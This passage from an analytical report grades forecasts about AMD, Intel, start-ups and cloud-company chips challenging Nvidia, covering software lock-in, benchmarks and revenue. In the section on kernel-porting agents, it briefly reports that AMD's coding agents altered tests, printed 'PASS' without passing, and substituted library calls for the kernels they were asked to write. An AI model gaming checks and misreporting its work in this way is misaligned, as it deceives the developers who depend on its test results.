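Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, contacted SemiAnalysis within hours of the article and discussed its findings with them the next morning. By April 2025 AMD had added MI300X GPUs to the automated tests that check each change to PyTorch, which had previously included none. It had also begun to court outside developers and was planning a cloud service where they could try its chips. *AMD 2.0* cited these changes as evidence of rapid progress and predicted that AMD's next-generation system "could be competitive" with Nvidia's in the second half of 2026.

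Nvidia was also improving its software, however, and the gap between its communication library and AMD's was growing. In 2023 Patel had asked why Nvidia wasn't building a simplified CUDA for researchers. By early 2025, developers using Nvidia's chips could choose among five Python-based languages for writing kernels. One of them, cuTile, aimed for 98% of the best possible speed in a tenth of the programming time. AMD supported Triton but had nothing comparable to most of the others.

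Triton also had a limit that the 2023 forecast had not allowed for. Its kernels ran below the best possible speed on Nvidia's GPUs and further below it on AMD's, so anyone who wanted the most from either chip still had to use its maker's own tools. OpenAI maintains Triton, whose lead developer told an audience in 2025 that artificial general intelligence "won't come from 10% faster matrix multiplications". Chip companies do care about that 10%, because it helps them sell chips.

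AMD did better at inference. Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, spent six months comparing the cost of running three large models. For companies that owned their GPUs, which chip was cheaper depended on the model and on how quickly users needed a reply. AMD's MI325X often gave more output per dollar than Nvidia's H200 on Meta's largest Llama model when both ran the same open-source software, but running the H200 on Nvidia's own inference software closed much of the gap. On DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, AMD had a small cost advantage in chat tasks within a narrow range of response times, which Chen, Patel and colleagues judged "not worth the pain of switching to and adopting ROCm".

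For companies that rented GPUs for less than six months, Nvidia was always the better value. More than 100 cloud firms offered short rentals of its chips, while only a handful offered AMD's. On a one-month contract, an MI300X cost over $2.50 an hour, about the same as an H200, but it needed to cost about $1.90 to be as good a value in chat tasks. Lock-in extends beyond code because the small rental market for AMD's chips keeps their prices high and gives developers few chances to learn ROCm.

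Chen and his co-authors also found that a quarter of the models they checked failed accuracy tests on AMD's chips. Users may not notice this kind of incompatibility, because the code still runs but gives slightly worse answers.

### The benchmarks of 2026

SemiAnalysis had by now turned its tests into InferenceX, a public benchmark that it runs continuously on hundreds of chips (Patel, Quilici and Shan 2026, *InferenceX v2*). In July 2026, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie 2026) raised the firm's estimate of AMD's prospects to "a great chance of success", provided that AMD sped up production of Helios, its first system to join 72 GPUs in a rack, and gave its own software engineers enough GPUs.

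SemiAnalysis also writes in the article that its first article on AMD's software gave AMD "a 0% chance" of closing the gap. That first article, published in December 2024, actually said that AMD had "a chance to be competitive with Nvidia on training" if its leaders invested more in software and testing. The later account makes the firm's change of mind look larger than it was.

By 2026 AMD had largely fixed its software for a single server, and competition had shifted to inference across many servers. Operators now often use separate groups of GPUs to process a user's prompt and to generate the answer, because the two tasks strain the hardware in different ways. They also spread a model's "experts", specialised parts of which only a few are active at a time, over dozens of GPUs. Developers had combined these techniques on Nvidia's chips since early 2024, but the first public instructions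 for doing so on AMD's chips came in January 2026.

AMD's versions of the techniques tended to work individually but fail when combined. Until March 2026, DeepSeek R1 scored close to zero on a test of school mathematics with one combination of settings, but above 95% when operators left out one of the techniques.

Vendors can choose benchmark settings that favor their own chips. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* used InferenceX data from March 2026 to show its MI355X producing text more cheaply than Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The comparison switched off a technique in which the model drafts several words ahead. AMD acknowledged that this technique speeds up inference, and Nvidia made heavier use of it, so putting the chips on "equal footing" removed one of Nvidia's advantages.

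In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) tried to make the test conditions more realistic. They recorded 393 of their own firm's sessions with an AI coding agent and replayed the pattern of requests on each chip. Such sessions are long and reuse most of their earlier text, so the system has to store and retrieve a lot of intermediate data. The August 2026 results depended heavily on the model and on the inference engine, the program that serves a model to its users. The middle column below covers open-source engines such as vLLM and SGLang, and the last covers ATOM, which AMD wrote for its own chips.

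| Model | AMD's MI355X on open-source engines | AMD's MI355X on ATOM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Nvidia's B200 on cost until 21 August, then behind | Faster than the B200 on one open-source engine, slower than on another |
| Kimi K3 | Unusable for long sessions in the first week | Cheaper than the GB300 NVL72 at some response times |
| GLM 5.3 | Up to 5 times as expensive as Nvidia at high speed | Cheaper than the GB300 NVL72 over part of the range |
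| Qwen3.5 | More than 20 times slower than Nvidia at one speed setting | – |
| MiniMax M3 | Far behind Nvidia | – |

AMD's clearest wins came from ATOM, which is not portable. Quilici and his co-authors write that most AI labs don't want to use it in production because it lacks many features. The 2023 forecast was that AMD would gain from shared software, but Nvidia was usually ahead on the shared engines. On GLM 5.3 at the highest speeds, Nvidia would have been cheaper to run even if AMD's chips had been free.

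A small omission in software, which no specification sheet would reveal, can help cause a large performance gap, as tests of the model MiniMax M3 show. In July, Shan and his co-authors reported that AMD had caught up with the B200 on this model in a test with short prompts. In August, in a test with long sessions, AMD fell far behind. One reason, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*, was that ROCm before version 7.14 had no function for copying many blocks of data in a single operation, so the GPUs could make little use of the server's ordinary memory.

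These rankings can change in a day, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calls its own result "a snapshot, not a verdict". Nvidia took the lead on DeepSeek V4 Pro after one round of improvements to vLLM, and a similar round could reverse that. Nvidia has gaps too, as with Kimi K3. The model is too large for a single B200 server, and vLLM at first couldn't combine two techniques that the model needed, so AMD's chip did better on short prompts.

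### AI agents that port kernels

If the main cost of leaving CUDA is skilled labour, AI that writes kernels could reduce that cost more than any shared standard has. Evidence for this appeared in 2026, when a team of two or three engineers at SemiAnalysis used coding agents to get new models running on AMD's chips on the day of release. An agent downloads the published instructions, starts the tests, traces any failure to its cause in the open-source engine and drafts a fix. Shan and his co-authors say that a team of that size couldn't have done this three to six months earlier.

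AMD uses the same approach in its own development. Its *GEAK V3* describes an agent that tunes kernels in three languages, including HIP and Triton. One rewrite by GEAK made a whole workload about 22% faster on the MI355X. Much of the work has been checking the results. AMD's engineers had to add safeguards against agents that altered the tests, printed "PASS" without passing or called a ready-made library when asked to write a kernel.

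Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had cut the work of getting a model running on AMD's MI355X from as much as 12 months to about three days, and had written almost all the kernels itself (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). The result covered only prompt processing for one model, and 12 months is the top of a range, so the typical saving may be smaller. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells Claude and has a partnership with AMD. In July, AMD announced that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027, and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

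Even with these caveats, a fall from months to days would remove much, though probably not all, of what has kept customers on CUDA. Each agent needs GPUs on which to test its code, and AMD has less than a tenth as many for its developers as Nvidia has for its own. Nvidia's engineers can use agents too, so both companies' software may improve quickly while the gap between them closes slowly.

If customers move from Nvidia to AMD's chips or Google's TPUs, Washington keeps its power to deny chips. Agents could also make it easier to move to Huawei's chips, which have their own software, CANN. That would matter far more to governments, because the difficulty of leaving CUDA has been one reason for Chinese developers to prefer Nvidia.

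### Which parts came true

The January 2023 forecast is too vague to score as a whole, because its reasonable readings lead to different grades. The grade for each reading follows.

| Reading of the forecast | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI developers work in PyTorch or similar tools and rarely write CUDA by hand | They do | Came true |
| The software underneath no longer favours Nvidia | New kernels and features still tend to work on Nvidia's chips first | Failed |
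| Buyers leave Nvidia in large numbers by the end of 2024 | AMD's share of data-centre GPUs was in the middle single digits in 2024 | Failed |
| Nvidia's lead is "permanently" weaker | No date could settle this | Too vague to score |

On the first reading, the forecast deserves little credit, because it was already largely true when Patel wrote. He noted in the same article that nearly all the generative AI models in the news used PyTorch, and that many researchers didn't know CUDA well. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate.

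The third reading fails even if we give the forecasts until the end of 2026 to come true. Nvidia still supplied about nine-tenths of the merchant market's computing power at the end of 2025. Large companies now run important work on other chips. Anthropic uses AMD's MI355X, and Microsoft plans to buy AMD's next generation of GPUs after skipping two because of problems with the MI300X. But these companies have engineers who can write kernels, or get them from AMD. Price has also played a part, because AMD has offered OpenAI and Meta shares that could be worth more than the chips they buy. Google's TPUs, the largest alternative, had their own software long before PyTorch 2.0.

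Forecasts in the other direction have done no better. SemiAnalysis recalls giving AMD a "0% chance", but that forecast had no date either, and the firm had abandoned it by April 2025. The firm also predicted that AMD's next system could be competitive in the second half of 2026. That period has not ended, and as of late August the chip had not yet appeared in the firm's benchmarks.

The most precise forecasts in this case were AMD's own development targets. AMD aimed to pass at least 90% as many of vLLM's mandatory tests as Nvidia by its July 2026 conference, but its progress reversed that week after managers moved GPUs away from the team. It also planned to match Nvidia by then in automated tests of its network card with Kubernetes, the system that manages most inference servers, but its coverage was 0% of Nvidia's when the conference opened.

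## Sales forecasts by AMD, Intel and the chip start-ups

AMD, Intel and many start-ups sell accelerators on the open market, so customers who want to leave Nvidia can buy from them. They also tell investors how much they expect to sell, which makes their forecasts easier to check than forecasts about software. Intel and some of the start-ups sold far less than they forecast. AMD has repeatedly sold more than it forecast, but this has barely changed Nvidia's market share because Nvidia's sales have grown about as fast.

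### Intel's promises, from Nervana to Gaudi

In August 2016 Intel, then the dominant maker of server processors, bought Nervana, a start-up that was designing a chip for training neural networks. That November Intel promised to cut model training time a hundredfold by 2020, compared with the fastest GPUs of the day. This was more specific than most forecasts in the field. Intel launched a Nervana training chip in November 2019. A month later it paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli start-up with a competing accelerator called Gaudi, and early in 2020 it stopped developing the Nervana chip. Intel's forecast failed, although training did get much faster in those years, mostly on Nvidia's GPUs.

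Intel's Gaudi chip was still a minor product when ChatGPT set off a rush for accelerators in late 2022. Reuters' *A year on, Intel's touted AI-chip deals have fallen short* (2024) reports that when Intel then prepared its public forecasts, its teams thought they could sell at most $500 million worth of AI chips. Pat Gelsinger, the chief executive, told them this was too low. According to one source, he said Intel had to project at least $1 billion because Nvidia was selling so much more.

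In July 2023 Gelsinger announced a "pipeline of opportunities" worth more than $1 billion, and by January 2024 Intel had told investors that deals worth more than $2 billion were possible. In April 2024 he forecast revenue of over $500 million for the year, but he abandoned that forecast on 31 October.

The first two figures are hard to grade because they describe a pipeline, the value of deals under discussion, and Intel pointed out to Reuters that no company turns all of its pipeline into revenue. Both failed if read as forecasts of 2024 sales, though they were hedged. The $500 million forecast was firm, and it failed by Intel's own account. Intel didn't publish Gaudi's revenue, so outsiders can't tell whether it reached half the forecast, which would have raised the grade to "in part".

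The private estimate was also too high, but it was more accurate than the public ones. Gelsinger seems to have arrived at his figure by looking at Nvidia's sales, with little regard for what Intel could supply. Two sources told Reuters that when he announced the $1 billion pipeline, Intel had not secured enough capacity at TSMC to deliver it.

Gelsinger told analysts that the shortfall was due to the transition from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and to "software ease of use", according to Constellation Research's *Intel defends Gaudi 3 as it misses 2024 sales targets* (2024). The transition should have been a temporary problem, but any company that replaces its chips every year or two will keep running into it. The software problem is the familiar difficulty of leaving Nvidia's CUDA. Gelsinger then described a smaller role for Gaudi, as a companion to Intel's general-purpose processors (CPUs) in companies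 that run AI models but don't train them.

In January 2025 Intel decided not to sell Falcon Shores, the planned successor to Gaudi. *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In*, a Bloomberg article published on Advisor Perspectives in August 2026, describes Intel's success with accelerators as limited so far. Intel's sales had recovered by then, though this was due to the wider boom in data centres.

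### AMD's forecasts for 2024

In October 2023, shortly before launching the MI300X, AMD gave its first forecast of 2024 revenue from Instinct, its line of accelerators. It raised the forecast every quarter, and actual revenue was just over $5 billion.

| Date of forecast | Instinct revenue forecast for 2024 | Forecast as a share of the result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Over $2 billion | 40% |
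| January 2024 | Over $3.5 billion | 70% |
| April 2024 | Over $4 billion | 80% |
| July 2024 | Over $4.5 billion | 90% |
| October 2024 | Over $5 billion | 100% |

AMD met all five of its forecasts, but the first was too low by a factor of 2.5. Investors punish a company that misses its target, so AMD had good reason to name a figure it was almost sure to reach. Intel was trying to persuade investors that it could compete with Nvidia, and talked about deals it might win. Comparing the two companies' forecasts for the same year therefore shows more about how each used its numbers than about which understood the market better.

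Nvidia's data-centre revenue over almost the same twelve months was $115.2 billion, so AMD's $5 billion was 4.2% of the two companies' combined total. If AMD had sold only the $2 billion it first forecast, its share would have been 1.7%. Beating that forecast by 150% added 2.5 percentage points to its share.

### The export ban of 2025 and the launch of Helios

AMD gave no figure for Instinct sales in 2025. In April the US government required a licence to export the MI308, an Instinct chip that AMD had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. AMD told analysts that summer that its AI chip revenue had fallen from a year earlier because the restrictions had nearly ended MI308 sales to China. It also took $800 million in charges, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. The US government later allowed some sales, and AMD (2026) reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China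 for the fourth quarter.

The episode confirmed that Washington can cut off Chinese buyers who turn from Nvidia to AMD.

AMD hasn't published Instinct's annual revenue for 2025, but analysts' figures imply it was about $7 billion. In March 2026, analysts expected AMD's data-centre GPU revenue to rise 114% that year to $15 billion, according to S&P Global (2026).

AMD's sales recovered in 2026. In the second quarter it reported data-centre revenue of $6.7 billion, up 107% from a year earlier (AMD, 2026). Sharma (2026), in *AMD postQ*, split this into $3.9 billion for server CPUs and $2.8 billion for GPUs. News reports often compare the total with Nvidia's as if it all came from accelerators. GPU revenue had tripled in a year, partly because the export ban had held down sales in the spring of 2025. Data-centre revenue reached $8.5 billion in the third quarter, and AMD expects its AI chips to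 bring in more than its server CPUs for the first time in the fourth quarter.

AMD delivered Helios, its 72-GPU rack, in the third quarter of 2026, as it had promised at an investor event in November 2025 (AMD, 2025). Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that AMD shipped its new MI455X GPU in volume that quarter, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks running. AMD's forecast concerned only the start of production, and the number of chips it ships is a harder test. In March analysts expected AMD to ship about 258,000 GPUs of this generation in 2026, enough for some 3,600 racks, but it is too early to check that forecast.

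AMD has very large orders. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years, and Meta made a similar agreement in early 2026. Each customer received warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent apiece as it installs the chips and AMD's share price rises. The warrants have become large enough to distort AMD's accounts. Their value changed by $1.1 billion in a single quarter (Blackwood 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). AMD also bought $1 billion of Meta's shares in October (Wheatley 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*).

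When a chipmaker invests in its customers, their purchases are weaker evidence that they prefer its chips. This also applies to Nvidia, which pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in 2025. But customers were already queuing for Nvidia's chips before it began investing in them, so AMD's sales probably depend more on such deals than Nvidia's do.

### Why the leader's share hardly moves

A rival's share depends on how fast it grows compared with the leader. Suppose a market has two sellers, and the rival's revenue divided by the leader's is q. The rival's share is then q / (1 + q). A year later, the ratio is:

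new q = old q × (rival's growth factor ÷ leader's growth factor)

If both double their sales, q stays the same and so does the rival's share, however good the rival's results look on their own.

AMD beat its own forecast for the third quarter of 2026 but lost share to Nvidia. Its data-centre revenue rose 97% from $4.3 billion a year earlier, while Nvidia's rose 110% from $51.2 billion. AMD's share of the two companies' combined data-centre revenue fell from about 7.8% to 7.4%.

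The table compares this with the previous quarter, for which an estimate of GPU sales alone is available. Nvidia's figures are its own and include networking equipment.

| | AMD, a year earlier | AMD, 2026 | Nvidia, a year earlier | Nvidia, 2026 | AMD's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, AMD's GPUs only | $0.9 billion | $2.8 billion | $41.0 billion | $89.0 billion | 2.2% → 3.1% |
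| Third quarter, all AMD's data-centre products | $4.3 billion | $8.5 billion | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion | 7.8% → 7.4% |

In the first row, AMD's sales tripled but its share rose by less than one point. If Nvidia's sales had not grown in the second row, the same sales performance would have raised AMD's share to 14%.

These shares count only two sellers, so they overstate AMD's share of the whole market. But they are based on revenue, so they understate AMD's share of computing power.

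AMD's and Nvidia's own forecasts imply that AMD will gain a little on Nvidia in 2027. In November AMD forecast that its total revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027 and that data-centre products would make up over 80% of it, according to an earnings-call transcript in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Together with AMD's results and outlook for 2026, this implies data-centre revenue of at least $75 billion, about 2.3 times the 2026 figure. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia expects its sales to rise 70% in its 2028 fiscal year, which covers roughly the same period. If both forecasts are right, AMD's share of the two companies' data-centre revenue will rise from 7.4% to roughly 10%.

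AMD's growth also depends on the same supply-chain bottlenecks as Nvidia's. Lisa Su said on the November call that AMD was working with suppliers of wafers, HBM and advanced packaging to increase output, and AMD's managers acknowledged that demand exceeded supply. Nvidia has committed more than $100 billion to its suppliers, which makes it harder for smaller rivals to get capacity.

### What analysts expected of AMD

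Analysts forecast AMD's revenue far more often than its market share. In October 2025, a week after the OpenAI agreement, the average analyst estimate collected by Visible Alpha (2025) put AMD's data-centre revenue at $22.9 billion in 2026 and $33.9 billion in 2027. AMD now expects that revenue to more than double, from $16.6 billion in 2025 to more than $33.2 billion in 2026. That would bring it close to the analysts' 2027 figure a year early.

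The analysts' skill score for 2026 is at most 1 − 10.3/16.6, or 0.38. They correctly predicted growth, but little more than a third of it. Unlike Intel's miss, theirs made a rival look weaker than it was. But much of the unexpected growth came from CPUs, for which AI agents have created new demand, so it is weaker evidence about AMD's accelerators. The analysts' March forecast of $15 billion for GPUs looks much more accurate, though it can't be graded until AMD closes its books for 2026.

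AMD made the clearest forecast of market share in November 2025, when Su said that it could win a "double-digit" share of the market for data-centre AI chips within three to five years. That forecast is not yet due. AMD would have 10% of the two companies' combined revenue if its GPU sales were one-ninth of Nvidia's data-centre sales. In the second quarter of 2026 they were about one thirty-second, so the ratio has to rise about 3.5-fold. Over the four years to mid-2030, that is a rise of about 37% a year. If Nvidia's sales grew 70% in one of those years, AMD's would have to grow 133%. Counting custom chips would make the market larger and the target harder to reach.

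### Three start-ups

According to Jon Peddie Research, about 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs. Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras challenged Nvidia with very different results, but they were among the best known and best funded, so their outcomes are weak evidence about the typical start-up.

**Graphcore**, a British company, was valued at about $2.8 billion in December 2020. In March 2022 it announced a computer called Good, which would perform more than ten billion billion operations per second and handle models with up to 500 trillion parameters. Graphcore planned to have it ready in 2024 but never delivered it. In 2022 the company's revenue was only $2.7 million, and it lost over $200 million. In late 2023 it stopped selling in China and blamed American export rules, which applied to its chips although the company was British. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group,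 bought Graphcore in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than its investors had put in.

**Groq** makes chips that answer AI prompts very quickly. Early in 2025 it reportedly told investors to expect more than $2 billion of revenue that year, then cut the figure to about $500 million in July. Investors still valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September, and in December Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for its technology and many of its staff. Groq's backers were right about the quality of its chips, but Nvidia can now use them too.

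**Cerebras** builds processors the size of a dinner plate, each from a whole silicon wafer. Investors valued it at about $4 billion in 2021, which turned out to be too low. When it applied to list its shares in 2024, one customer, the Abu Dhabi company G42, accounted for 87% of its recent revenue, and an American security review of G42's stake delayed the listing. Cerebras withdrew the application in October 2025, then in May 2026 held the largest initial share sale in the chip industry's history. It has a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, and AMD plans to combine Cerebras's machines with Helios for customers who need very fast replies.

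Of the three, only Cerebras has succeeded as an independent company. It competes mainly on speed of response and has so far not caught up with Nvidia. Mitesh Agrawal, who runs another start-up, Positron, told Bloomberg that no company counts as a competitor of Nvidia until it has at least a tenth of Nvidia's revenue. By that test, even AMD falls short in data centres. Its data-centre revenue, including CPUs, was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about one-thirteenth of Nvidia's.

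### The forecast of $100 billion a year

In November 2025, Su told investors that AMD's data-centre chips would bring in $100 billion a year within five years, the largest forecast whose deadline has not yet passed. AMD reports the revenue of its data-centre segment, so its accounts for 2030, due in early 2031, will show whether the forecast was right.

On that reading, the forecast is well on track. Growing from $16.6 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2030 takes 43% a year, and AMD expects to grow more than 100% in 2026. If it also meets its forecast for 2027, it will need only about 10% a year after that, and could reach $100 billion in 2028. Even $58 billion in 2030 would be half the predicted change, enough for the grade "in part". The most obvious way for the forecast to fail is a collapse in AI spending.

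But AMD could reach $100 billion without selling any accelerators. It expects the market for server CPUs to grow to about $220 billion by 2030, and at the November 2025 event it set a target of more than half of that market. Half would be about $110 billion.

AMD's estimate of the market has also grown. When Su spoke, AMD expected the market for data-centre chips to be $1 trillion in 2030, so $100 billion would have been a tenth of it. In July 2026 AMD estimated that total spending on computing chips would approach $2 trillion by 2030, which would make $100 billion about a twentieth.

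| Reading of the forecast | Needed in 2030 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's data-centre revenue, CPUs included | $100 billion | At least $33 billion expected |
| AMD's accelerator revenue alone | $100 billion | About $15 billion expected by analysts |
| A tenth of the accelerator market, on AMD's estimate of its size | $140 billion | About $15 billion expected by analysts |

The first reading is the fair one for judging Su's forecast, because it matches what she said. The third matters for whether Nvidia's customers have a real alternative. Meeting the forecast on that reading would take more than nine times the GPU revenue that analysts expect AMD to earn in 2026, and would still leave nine-tenths of the market to Nvidia and the makers of custom chips.

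## Forecasts that cloud companies' own chips would take Nvidia's share

Google has taken more share from Nvidia than any other rival, and is also one of Nvidia's largest customers. At the end of 2025 it owned AI chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs supplied almost 4 million of these (plausible range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design custom AI chips, which analysts usually call ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), but Nvidia had supplied most of the computing power that each of them owned.

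### Why a very large buyer designs its own chip

A company that buys GPUs pays Nvidia's margin on each one. With Trainium2, computing power equal to one H100 cost Amazon about $6,000, when Nvidia's customers were paying over $20,000. The saving has to cover the cost of designing the chip and writing its software, which hardly depends on how many chips the company makes:

break-even quantity = fixed cost ÷ saving per H100-equivalent

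If the fixed cost is $1 billion and the saving is $14,000 per H100-equivalent, the chip pays for itself after about 71,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon had installed 930,000 by early 2026. A company that needed only 5,000 would save $70 million, leaving it with a net loss of $930 million. The real saving is probably smaller, because Nvidia's newer GPUs cost less for the same computing power and the largest buyers can bargain. But even if the saving were only $3,000, Amazon would have passed the break-even point of about 333,000.

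The fixed cost also recurs with each generation. Nvidia now releases new GPUs every year, and Google released four new TPU systems in 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*).

A custom chip suits a buyer whose workload changes slowly, since its designers can leave out whatever the job doesn't need. Meta's MTIA chips run inference for Facebook and Instagram, where the same few models serve billions of people. Meta still trains its most advanced models on Nvidia's GPUs, and in February 2026 it agreed to buy millions more Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). But the models may change while engineers are still designing a custom chip. Microsoft reportedly designed its first accelerator, the Maia 100, more for image processing than for generative AI, and never used it at scale in its AI services.

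Google also avoids most of the difficulty of leaving CUDA. Its own engineers write the models, the compiler and the kernels, and for internal use they need to support only the models that Google runs. SemiAnalysis estimates that TPUs sustain about 90% of their rated speed on transformers, the design behind today's language models, while GPUs sustain 70–80%. Google rates Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Nvidia's Blackwell has a rated speed of about 5,000. If SemiAnalysis is right, Ironwood sustains about 4,150 and Blackwell 3,500 to 4,000, and a count in H100-equivalents understates Google's share of useful work, at least on the models that Google's engineers have tuned.

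Few companies can turn a chip's architecture into a design that TSMC can manufacture, so most hire Broadcom or Marvell to do it. The two hold roughly 95% of the market for this service. Broadcom has worked on the TPU since 2014, and its other customers include Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Marvell has worked with Amazon on Trainium and with Microsoft on Maia. A company that hires Broadcom doesn't have to build a large chip-design department, but it still needs to use enough chips to cover the cost. In spring 2026 Broadcom had only six major customers for custom accelerators.

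### Google's head start

Google began using its first TPU in 2015 and announced it a year later. In 2017 it reported that the chip ran neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of the day. The first TPU could only run models, not train them, so its speed did not show that GPUs were about to lose the market. Google added training in the second generation and began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. It did not sell the chips, and most researchers outside Google went on writing code for Nvidia's GPUs.

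Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and introduced Trainium in 2020. The programme became large only with the second generation, Trainium2, and largely because of one customer, Anthropic. By October 2025 Amazon had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic at a site in Indiana, more than a third of the 1.4 million it had installed by early 2026. Trainium4, two generations later, will work with Nvidia's technology for linking chips, so customers can combine the two companies' accelerators in one cluster.

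Microsoft and Meta started later and have had more trouble. The Maia 200 reached Microsoft's data centres in January 2026, about six months late, after OpenAI asked for design changes and members of the chip team left. It now runs OpenAI models and Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Meta announced four new generations of MTIA in March 2026, for use by the end of 2027. A month later, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce reported in its *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) that delays to Meta's chips were increasing the company's demand for GPUs. TrendForce now expects Meta to speed up its own chips only in 2027.

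Tesla spent years on Dojo, a chip and computer for training its driving software, but disbanded the team in August 2025 and relied on Nvidia's hardware instead.

Google is the only cloud company that installs more AI servers with custom chips than with GPUs. TrendForce estimates in *CSPs Accelerate ASIC Push in 2H26, Challenging NVIDIA* (2026) that TPUs will make up nearly 78% of the AI servers Google takes delivery of in 2026. Amazon comes second, and EMSNow reports that TrendForce expects Trainium to account for over 40% of Amazon's AI servers in 2026.

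### Two early judgements

Schell (2023) reviewed Nvidia's rivals at the end of that year for the market research firm ABI Research, in *Is NVIDIA's AI Dominance in High-Performance Computing Being Challenged?* Buyers were looking for alternatives because Nvidia's GPUs were expensive, hard to get and tied to CUDA. But Schell concluded that Nvidia "should not be too worried", because its chips still performed best, developers were sticking with its software, and it was about to start releasing new GPUs every year instead of every two.

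Schell gave no date or figure. The forecast was right if it was about sales, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue has since multiplied, but wrong if it meant that Nvidia would keep nearly the whole market. Nvidia supplied only 65.5% of the computing power that the five largest chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

Schell also expected the challenge to come from Intel and AMD rather than cloud companies. The article addressed its advice to those two chipmakers, and its examples of customers leaving Nvidia included Stability AI, which had chosen Intel's Gaudi 2. It gave Google's and Amazon's chips one line each. Intel then missed its modest sales forecast for 2024, while Google became Nvidia's largest rival.

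SemiAnalysis came closer on the mechanism a year later, when it wrote in December 2024 that Amazon was "on a path to eventually providing a competitive custom silicon" for both training and inference. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) quote that line approvingly in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. Amazon's progress since then supports the forecast, though it set no deadline.

### When custom chips would overtake GPUs

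Within a year, forecasters named 2026, 2027 and 2028 as the year in which shipments of custom chips would pass those of GPUs.

The earliest date was 2026, when TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025), published in October 2025, forecast that custom chips would overtake GPUs as cloud companies and Chinese firms installed more of them. It put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70% in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027*, published in January 2026, forecast that custom chips would overtake GPUs in 2028, when it expected their shipments to exceed 15 million. *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), published in October 2026 by the Taiwanese technology news and research company DIGITIMES, forecast 2027.

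DIGITIMES gives growth rates as well as totals, so its estimates for 2026 can be worked out by division.

| High-end cloud accelerators (millions of chips) | 2026, derived | 2027, forecast | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All custom chips | 7.2 | 15.3 | 111% |
| of which Google | 3.4 | 8.0 | 134% |
| All GPUs | 8.5 | 10.7 | 25% |
| of which Nvidia | 7.7 | 9.1 | 18% |
| Nvidia's share of the total | 49% | 35% | |

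On these estimates GPUs are still about 1.3 million chips ahead in 2026, so TrendForce's date was too early. However, TrendForce's sentence may refer only to growth. Counterpoint's date looks a year too late, although Counterpoint and DIGITIMES may not count exactly the same chips. Counterpoint expected Google to have 52% of custom chips in 2027, and the DIGITIMES figures also give 52%.

In September 2025, DIGITIMES forecast that shipments of high-end custom chips would grow 21% a year until 2029 and those of GPUs 7% a year (DIGITIMES, 2025). At that rate, custom chip shipments would multiply by about 2.1 in four years, but DIGITIMES now expects that much growth in 2027 alone.

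Its forecast for the nearer future was much more accurate. In December 2025 Lee and Kuo reported that DIGITIMES expected Google to ship 3.325 million TPUs in 2026. The figure derived from its October estimate is 3.42 million, a difference of 3%. Forecasting one company's shipments a year ahead is considerably easier than forecasting a whole market four years ahead, because Google has to reserve manufacturing capacity long before the chips ship.

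### Custom chips' share in 2026

The most widely quoted forecast for 2026 comes from TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026), which predicted in January that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments and servers with GPUs 69.7%. In April TrendForce lowered the share for custom chips slightly because of the delays at Meta.

TrendForce's figure is far below the 46% that the DIGITIMES figures imply for the same year. TrendForce counts AI servers of all types, while DIGITIMES counts individual chips in the high-end cloud market, and neither measures computing power. The choice of market and unit can change the estimate by almost 20 points.

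Growth rates can also mislead, because custom chips start from a much smaller base than GPUs. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast, without naming its author, that shipments of custom chips would grow 44.6% in 2026 and those of GPUs 16.1%. If those rates applied to TrendForce's server figures, the share of servers with custom chips would rise only from about 24% to 28%. DIGITIMES expected faster growth for both, 64.2% for servers with custom chips and 43.8% for those with GPUs, but its forecast implies a smaller gain in share because the ratio of the two growth factors is 1.14, compared with 1.25 in the forecast that Tom's Hardware cites.

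Measured in computing power, Google may have gained nothing in 2026, since its shipments appear to have grown no faster than the whole market.

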